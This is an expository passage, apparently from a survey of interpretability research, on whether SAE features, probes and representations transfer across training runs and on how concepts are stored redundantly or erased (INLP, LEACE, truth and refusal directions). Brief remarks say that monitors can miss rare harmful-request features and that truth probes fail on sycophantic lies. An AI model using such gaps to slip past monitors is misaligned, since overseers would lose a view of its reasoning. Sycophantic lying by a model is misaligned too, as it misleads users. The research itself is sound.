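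The recovery in explained variance is weaker evidence than it looks. McCann also studied a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters that checks brackets, and tested the SAE on pure noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the rotated activations of other runs. An SAE can therefore score very well on data that contain none of the network's features, as long as their overall spread matches that of the activations, and a fitted rotation produces this match.

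A harder test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activity in the run its SAE was trained on and in another run was below 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. If the networks differed only by a rotation, the correlation would be 1. McCann calls the remaining difference a small residual, but the correlations seem too low for that description. The rotation explains why an SAE fails so badly on another run, but it leaves much of the difference between individual features unexplained.

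### Similar dictionaries in different coordinates

McCann also reports that when each run had its own SAE, the decoder columns (the directions from which an SAE rebuilds activations) matched closely across runs, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations. In the intermediate layers, the average cosine similarity between a column and its closest match in another run was 0.91 to 0.93.

If one run's activations were a randomly rotated copy of another's, the feature directions would rotate with them, and the cosine similarity between best-matching latents should be far lower. These SAEs have 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, and a random direction's best match among 4,096 others has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

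McCann's explanation, that the decoder columns match while the encoder "reads from a rotated frame", mostly restates the observation. An SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates, because the decoder has to reconstruct the encoder's input. If nearly the same columns reconstruct the activations of both runs, either the runs share their directions or the choice of columns hardly matters for reconstruction.

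The second possibility fits the result on noise, and the resemblance may come from the SAEs' starting weights. McCann trained each SAE on about 65,000 tokens (256 sequences of 256 tokens), where other studies use billions. The paper doesn't state the SAEs' seeds. If the SAEs all started from the same random weights and training moved the columns only a little, they would still resemble each other, whatever the networks had learned. Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching features between layers of those models probably depended on the shared seed.

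SAEs trained on a *single* model often match much less well. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found average best cosines of at most 0.32 between SAEs trained with different seeds on a Pythia model of the same size. The comparison is not exact, because they used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents and are less stable than the type McCann used. Repeating McCann's experiment with different SAE seeds would settle whether the rotation account is right. If the cosines fell to around 0.16 and rotating the columns by R then raised them, the account would be right and the published match would be an artefact.

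This doubt concerns the dictionaries. The finding that coordinates do not carry over from one training run to another does not depend on them, because the rotation was fitted directly to the activations.

### The case for convergence

Nine runs of one architecture on one data set are a limited test. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

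Their claim is about the RSM, which they call the kernel, so it does not depend on rotations. To compare two kernels, they find each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. The score, called mutual nearest neighbours, is the average of this fraction over inputs. If k is 10 and the lists share two inputs on average, the score is 0.2.

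Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes for different networks learning similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Second, larger networks are more likely to come close to the best solution, whatever their architecture. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, so spare capacity doesn't lead to arbitrary ones. This third cause resembles Braun and colleagues' result for linear networks,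 where minimising the size of the weights fixes the representation except for a rotation or reflection.

Huh and colleagues also derive what certain networks converge to in an idealised world. These networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the best solution, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If thunder and lightning occur together four times as often as chance, their dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant, both in a network trained on sound and in one trained on images. The proof requires every observation to preserve all the information about the underlying event. Captions lose some of it, and the agreement did rise when Huh and colleagues used more detailed ones. Even in the idealised world,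 only the dot products are fixed, so two perfectly converged networks could still differ by any rotation. McCann's result is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis.

Agreement between vision and language was also modest. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average 1.6 of ten neighbours were the same. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

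### Tests of the convergence claim

Some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width. For two unrelated networks, each with d independent units of equal variance, the expected CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n. Real activations are less evenly spread, so they inflate the score less. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

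They correct the score by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recomputing the score each time, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If this threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.2, and anything below 0.30 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and they no longer saw a systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between neighbours did not become similar in the same way. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis,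 named after Aristotle, that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

Later studies dispute how robust even this trend is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it does not extend to recent language models, whose alignment with vision models levels off as they get better at reasoning benchmarks. It also criticises the one-to-one pairing of pictures and captions, since one picture can fit many captions and vice versa. Agreement drops sharply in larger samples, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that this is at least partly because the number of neighbours compared stays fixed as the sample grows. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent of a thousand inputs but the closest 0.001 percent of a million, which makes the test stricter.

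The results depend a good deal on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovers the trend for newer models when the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates agreement about the scene from a model's sensitivity to the caption's wording. Correcting for that sensitivity changes which models rank as most aligned.

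*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly on the overall pattern of distances between sentences and less on which sentences are close neighbours. This is close to the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found across vision and language. Models converge on some measures, but nobody has found one on which different kinds of model come close to full agreement. Most methods for reading concepts from activations also need more than shared neighbourhoods. Even a refitted linear probe works only if a flat boundary still separates the two classes.

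### Similar outputs with different insides

Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar representations, but for the last layer there is a theorem about models that behave identically. A language model gives the next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is a vector belonging to the token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible matrix maps the final activations of one onto those of the other. A linear probe fitted separately to each model would therefore work equally well on both.

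Trained models only ever have similar probabilities, not identical ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that similar probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference between outputs by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and is closely related to the error that training minimises. For any positive divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose representations are far from being related by a matrix.

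An example with four labels and two dimensions shows how this can happen. The networks below classify photographs, and each label's vector g points in the same direction as the activation for that label's photographs.

| Photograph | Activation in network 1 | Activation in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| lorry | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

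Suppose the label vectors have length 10. For a photograph of a cat, network 1 gives "cat" a score of 10, "dog" and "lorry" 0, and "car" −10. Network 2 swaps the scores of "dog" and "car". Both networks give "cat" a probability of 99.99 percent, and the KL divergence between their output distributions is about 0.0005. Doubling the length of the label vectors reduces the divergence to about 0.00000004 without changing the activations.

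No matrix maps one set of activations onto the other, because cat and car are opposites in network 1 and perpendicular in network 2. In network 1, the probe w = (1, 1) separates animals from vehicles perfectly. In network 2, the two animals average to (0, 0) and so do the two vehicles, so every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. Refitting the probe on network 2 therefore doesn't help, although it would if the networks differed only by a change of coordinates.

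The construction works because the networks are nearly certain of the right answer, which makes the order of the wrong answers almost irrelevant to the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and these seem to arise in a similar way. Language models can probably differ less in this way, because a text usually has several plausible continuations and the model has to get their relative probabilities right. The paper also defines a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives unlikely labels more weight. Networks that are close by this distance are guaranteed to have similar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations, which fits the claim that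 representations converge as networks get larger.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. The activity of each hidden unit can also be shown as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network, then used gradient descent to train the second to draw the same skull.

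The bred and trained networks produced matching pictures, but their hidden units differed. The bred network came close to having one part for each regularity in the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because several disconnected pieces handle what could be a single concept, and entangled because those pieces interfere with unrelated concepts. In an image generator with this problem, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. When the researchers varied individual weights, changes to the bred networks came much closer to altering one underlying aspect of the picture at a time than changes to the trained networks did.

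The two skull networks are good evidence that networks can compute the same function with very different internal representations, even when nobody designed them to show this, as Braun and colleagues did with their elephant examples. They are weak evidence about repeated training because they came from different search procedures, one of which built up its network gradually through many other images. Each network also performs only one small task, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence from networks that perform many tasks and say that special-purpose networks might not converge. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations, but present this as a hypothesis.

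### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching compares representations by use. Take the first layers of network A, the sender, and the last layers of network B, the receiver, and join them with a simple trainable map s:

stitched network = (late layers of B) ∘ s ∘ (early layers of A)

All the original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only s, usually a linear map, until the combination performs the task as well as it can. If the combination does as well as B alone, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information at the point where they are joined. Huh and colleagues cite several such successes as evidence for convergence, including a single linear map that connects a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images.

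Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched together successfully without representing the same things. Their receiver recognised greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0 percent accuracy, while their sender had only ever seen patches of plain colour. They assigned a colour to each digit, for example red to "zero", and trained the stitch on the patches. The stitched network reached 100 percent accuracy at every layer they tried, although none of its inputs contained a digit.

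An example with two classes shows how this works. Let the sender represent red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), and let the receiver output "zero" for activations near (4, 1) and "one" for those near (1, 4). The stitch [[4, 1], [1, 4]] maps red to (4, 1) and green to (1, 4), so every output is correct. The sender only has to produce a separate cluster for each class. Smith and colleagues confirmed this without a sender. They drew ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and stitched these into a digit model with full success. They also stitched a model trained on ordinary photographs into one that recognises bird songs.

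These tests departed from normal practice by training the stitch on a task that the receiver had never learned. In a more conventional test, the background colour always corresponded to the digit, and a sender that had learned to use only the colour was still compatible with a receiver that used only the shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a 2026 reply, accepts the problem and attributes it to differences in which changes to the input leave each network's output unchanged. Changing the shape does not affect a colour model, just as changing the colour does not affect a digit model, and standard stitching cannot detect this difference. The paper proposes a test that requires compatibility in both directions.

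How much a successful stitch proves depends on how flexible the map was and what it was fitted to. McCann's rotation has to match the activations for each token, without labels, and it cannot stretch anything, so it could not have turned colours into digits in this way. Huh and colleagues also describe an experiment that needed no trained map. It represented each input by its similarities to other inputs, which let an encoder for English text work with a decoder trained on French. This could only work if the two models agreed on how the inputs relate to each other.

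### Retraining the reader on one model

The comparisons so far have been between different networks. When two SAEs are trained on the same network, its activations are the same for both, so any difference between them comes from the SAEs themselves. To measure this difference, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

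SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. When nine SAEs on Pythia were compared instead of two, about 35 percent of the latents still appeared in only one. SAEs with more latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

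Some latents without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would fire. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to short runs of characters inside longer words. An auditor who fails to find a concept in a single dictionary therefore learns little about whether the model represents it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a list of the features the model uses.

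### Which features come back

Comparing two SAEs can show that a feature is missing from one of them, but not how often it would reappear in further training runs. To measure this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They classed a feature as stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. Paulo and Belrose reported a lower figure for shared features, but they used larger dictionaries and a stricter standard that also required the encoders to match, so the two results do not contradict each other.

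The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some stable features from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones firing less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent). Deleting the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction far more. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their automatic explanations mentioned substrings in 39 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the stable ones. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare kind of harmful request would barely affect them, even though a monitor might need that feature.

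The type of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for the same layer show.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on latent size | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

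The most stable type also loses the most information. More training reduces the instability, but about 8 percent of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, but automatic explanations of them could still score well. So a convincing description of a feature doesn't guarantee that another SAE would find it, or even that the model has learned anything.

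### Shared subspaces

When a feature fails to return, the new SAE may have lost the information or may have divided it up differently. The three directions used earlier for French, harm and the spare direction show how the latter can happen:

- one dictionary: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- another dictionary: (2, 1, 2)/3, (1, 2, −2)/3, (2, −2, −1)/3

The highest cosine between any direction in the first dictionary and any in the second is 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7, so by the usual count they share no latents. But both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space, and either can reconstruct any activation in it if its latents can be negative. If they can't, each dictionary would also need the opposite directions. If most activations lay along directions in the second dictionary, an SAE would tend to learn that one, because it could represent each of those activations with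 one latent instead of three. If activations are spread evenly over the space, neither dictionary is sparser, and the random seed determines which one the SAE learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained several SAEs on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature that one SAE learned for the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of appearing in another.

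In GPT-2, the unstable features are also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Measured by effective rank, they occupy about 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable features. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also describe the unstable features in another well. However, this subspace is still large, and even a random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would capture 60 percent of the variance of an average vector, so the overlap is informative mainly for the leading directions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

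In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the stronger view that true features exist. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary describes the activations as efficiently. An SAE too small to represent all the atoms should recover the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones.

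In two large models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, about 70 percent of the features in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method whose results depend heavily on the data, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 percent.

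This fits the finding that frequent features are the stable ones, and it would explain why large dictionaries overlap less, since more of their latents represent rare atoms. But it leaves 30 percent of even the smaller dictionary unexplained. The assumption that activations are exact sums of atoms also rules out the case where activations spread evenly across a subspace, which can then be divided in many ways.

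Researchers can also increase agreement between SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights during training and raised the share of strictly shared features from under 2 percent to about 35 percent of the latents that remained in use. Most of this increase came from having fewer latents in use, since only 1,699 of 16,384 survived at the sparsity used for the count. The number of shared features rose from at most 330 to roughly 600. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

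### What a reader can take from one run to another

Coordinates do not carry over between trained models, so a probe or steering vector from one run needs at least a fitted rotation before it can be used on another. Refitting it on new labelled data is better, because much of the difference in individual features remains after rotation. The most reproducible property is which inputs lie near which others, and models of the same kind also share much of the overall pattern of distances. Neither similarity guarantees that a refitted linear probe will work, but the known counterexamples are small networks or classifiers that assign almost all probability to one answer.

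When several SAEs are trained on the same model, common features recur more reliably than individual rare features, and so do the subspaces that the rare features span. An auditor can check whether a given feature recurs by training a few more SAEs with different seeds. If the auditor can name a rare concept in advance, a supervised probe avoids the problem. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so the seed hardly matters, although the choice of examples still does.

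## One concept stored in many places

Fitting a logistic probe twice to the same examples gives the same direction, but the network may hold the concept in other places too. A concept is redundant if a reader can recover it from each of several separate parts of an activation or a network. "Recover" needs a standard, such as reaching 90 percent of the accuracy that the whole activation allows. Three kinds of redundancy are easy to confuse:

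- across units, where several non-overlapping groups of units are each enough;
- across directions, where the concept can still be read after someone removes its best single direction;
- across layers, where the activations at several layers are each enough.

### Sixteen noisy copies

Let a concept c be +1 when present and −1 when absent, and let each of 16 units hold a copy of c plus its own normal noise with standard deviation 2. A reader adds up n of the units and takes the sign of the total. The total is n·c plus noise with a standard deviation of only 2√n, so the reader is right with probability Φ(√n/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

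| Units read | Share correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 15 | 97% |
| 16 | 98% |

Any eight of the 16 units identify the concept as accurately as any other eight, and removing one unit lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The concept is redundant across units, but it lies along one direction. The class averages are (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1), so everything perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) is noise. Removing that direction therefore removes all information about the concept.

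Rotating the layer can put this direction on the first unit. That unit then holds +4 or −4 with the same noise as before, and the other 15 hold only noise. Reading the first unit alone gives the right answer 98 percent of the time. A refitted linear probe is exactly as accurate as it was before the rotation. Redundancy across units therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

The example also shows that counting perpendicular readers is a poor way to count a concept's directions. A reader that adds up units 1 to 8 is perpendicular to one that adds up units 9 to 16, and both are right 92 percent of the time. If the noise were ten times smaller, each unit would be an almost perfect reader by itself, so there would be 16 perpendicular readers of a concept with one direction.

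### Random subsets of a real layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the units in a network's last hidden layer and trained a linear probe on that subset for a new task. Their measure is

DR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a chosen fraction of the full layer's performance. With the fraction set at 0.9, six of the 16 units above are enough, so DR is about 0.63. After the rotation DR falls to 0.19, because a subset is useless unless it happens to include the first unit, and it takes 13 units to make that likely enough.

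The main network was ResNet50, which has 2,048 units in this layer. At the same 0.9 standard, a random 10 percent of them was enough to sort photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or pets into 37 breeds. Sorting objects into 100 classes required 50 percent of the units, and sorting flowers into 102 kinds required 80 percent. Different random subsets of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy, so the useful units were not concentrated in one group.

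Networks were more redundant when they were trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to their images, or trained on more data. The strength of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made almost no difference, even though dropout might be expected to force a network to spread its information. The width of the layer mattered more, and in a version with only eight units, the probe needed about 90 percent of them.

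A random subset of more than about 20 percent of the layer's units did roughly as well as the same number of top principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). This looks like the 16-unit example with more concepts, where a limited number of directions are each spread over many units. But the averages hide some losses. When Nanda and colleagues dropped units, the errors fell mostly on a few classes, so a layer can be redundant for most concepts and still lose the one a monitor relies on.

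### Removing a concept again and again

The obvious test for several directions is to remove one and try to read the concept again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept, with weights w.
2. Replace every activation x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w), which removes the part along w.
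3. Fit a new classifier to the result, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

They applied it to GloVe, a set of vectors that each represent one word, using words labelled as leaning male or female. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. They conclude that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions encode gender.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the number of rounds. The labels came from projecting each word onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", so one direction separated the two groups by construction. INLP kept finding other directions because they correlated with that one.

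Two units are enough to reproduce the effect. If the activation is (c + n, n), where n is shared noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe is (1, −1), which cancels the noise and reads c exactly. Removing that direction leaves c/2 + n in both units, and a new probe trained on this is still right 69 percent of the time. INLP then removes a second direction, which leaves (0, 0). It used two directions to remove a concept that was added only to the first unit, and it also destroyed n, which might have been another concept.

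INLP removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which is generally different from the direction along which the concept shifts the activations. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. If the rows of X are centred activations and y contains the labels, the best predictor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction to remove is Xᵀy. In their experiments on word vectors, removing one well-chosen direction stopped linear readers from recovering gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference of means protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. In the two-unit example, that projection leaves (0, n).

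### When no linear reader beats a constant

*LEACE* (2023) shows how much must be removed from activations to keep linear classifiers from detecting a concept. It proves that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the score, such as the one used in logistic regression.

The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of that class's mean activation, so if the class means are equal, the average score is the same for every class. Giving every input that average score then does at least as well under a convex loss, because the average loss over varying scores is at least the loss at their average. If the means differ, starting from the best constant score and adding a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

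The method of the same name makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes it is

r(x) = x − d·(w·(x − μ))/(w·d), with w = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It uses the best predictor w to estimate how far the concept has shifted an activation, then subtracts that shift along d. In the two-unit example w is (1, −1) and d points along (1, 0), so (c + n, n) becomes (n, n). The concept is gone and the noise is intact in both units.

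Erasing a concept with two values never requires removing more than one direction, and erasing one with k values requires removing at most k − 1. When LEACE erased 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Most of the apparent copies of the concept came from INLP's fitting procedure.

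The theorem also rules out redundancy across directions for a two-valued concept on one fixed set of inputs, as long as the reader is linear and evaluated by its loss. Even two perfect copies of the concept, (c, c), lie along the single direction (1, 1). An argument for several directions must therefore use different kinds of input or nonlinear readers.

The guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose one unit takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 when the concept is present and −1, −1, −1 and 3 when it is absent. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives a constant, but the unit's sign correctly indicates whether the concept is present in six of the eight cases. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also still be informative by AUC when the class means are equal. The guarantee also applies only to the data used for the erasure.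 On new data the class means may differ a little, so a linear reader can do better than chance.

### What nonlinear readers still find

Two classes can have equal means and still differ in other ways. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) and (1, −2) when the concept is present, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) when it is absent. LEACE removes the first coordinate, and both classes then average zero on the second. Checking whether the second coordinate is more than 1.5 away from zero still separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two points in each group.

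The amount of leftover information can be large. After all 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy. Another nonlinear reader, a support vector machine (SVM), did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one kind of reader's failure to recover a concept is weak evidence that the information is gone.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found the opposite pattern. After an erasure, neural networks trained to read the concept fell to chance, while an SVM reached about 80 percent. After a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, so the information had survived the erasure and the networks had failed earlier because they trained badly.

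Some newer methods do better against nonlinear readers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear reader predicted gender from erased biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. They still identified the person's profession about 74 percent of the time. No such test covers every possible reader. *LEACE* notes that an activation could in principle hold a concept in an encrypted form that no practical reader could extract.

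### One truth direction or several

Researchers have debated the number of directions more for truth than for any other concept. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues for a single low-dimensional subspace, in which one boundary separates true from false statements on subjects as different as arithmetic and geography. It also suggests that training might produce this subspace because tracking whether earlier statements were true helps a model predict text if true statements tend to occur near each other.

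A direction that separates true from false affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements. This agrees with an earlier finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses under negation.

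Two units can show the same behaviour.

| Statement | Activation | Reading by (2, 3) | Reading by (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| affirmative, true | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 |
| affirmative, false | (−2, −3) | −13 | −2 |
| negated, true | (2, −3) | −5 | 2 |
| negated, false | (−2, 3) | 5 | −2 |

Across all four kinds of statement, the means for true and false differ only on the first unit. LEACE removes that unit's contribution, so no linear probe fitted to the mixture can do better than a constant prediction. Among the affirmative statements alone, the second unit still separates true from false perfectly. The number of directions the concept has therefore depends on which inputs one groups together. He and colleagues found the same thing in chest X-rays. After they erased the information about whether a patient had a chest tube, readers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

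Vicidomini's second argument is weaker. On well-known facts, the dominant direction of the differences between paired true and false sentences had an AUC of 0.938, against 0.989 for a logistic probe. On a mixture of less familiar material, the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini takes a wider gap to mean that truth occupies more dimensions. But a logistic probe also uses a single direction, only a better chosen one. In the (c + n, n) example, the probe beats the mean difference even though the concept has only one direction.

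The broadest evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But all of these probes failed on sycophantic lies (AUC of about 0.55), in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. One probe trained on every kind together worked well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Poor transfer between two probes therefore doesn't show that a shared direction is missing, since each probe may have learned a narrower one.

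Comparing probes by cosine similarity can also make them look more different than they are. The cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero, even though a probe trained on the first kind had an AUC of 0.99 on the second. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions, so most of a probe's weights hardly affect its scores. Suppose that unit 1 has a standard deviation of 1 and unit 2 one of 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, yet their scores correlate at 0.995. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

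cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The same problem could affect *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which found across 16 models that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites and took this as evidence for a subspace with more than one dimension.

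Ying and colleagues then used a version of INLP to look for general and specialised directions separately. When fitted to all the kinds of truth and lying together, it found five perpendicular directions that each worked across all of them. Since INLP can find several directions where one would do, these five are weak evidence for five separate general encodings. A second result is more informative: after removing the directions shared by all or several of the kinds, they could still find directions that worked well for one kind but performed close to chance on the others. Truth therefore seems to have a shared component and several specialised ones. But some of the specialised components may reflect quirks of the examples, most of which a language model wrote.

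Refusal shows a similar mixture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. It also found a core of SAE latents that the categories share.

### The same concept in several layers

A transformer can make a concept readable at many layers without storing it many times, because the residual stream carries forward whatever a layer adds. Successful probes at 20 layers may all be reading the same copy. The direction that encodes the concept can still change between layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer, appearing in earlier layers for factual questions and in later ones for reasoning tasks.

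A concept erased at one layer may reappear in the next. Later layers can turn a remaining nonlinear trace of the concept back into a linear one, and other components can partly make up for the loss. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, passes the altered activations to the next layer, and repeats the process through the rest of the network.

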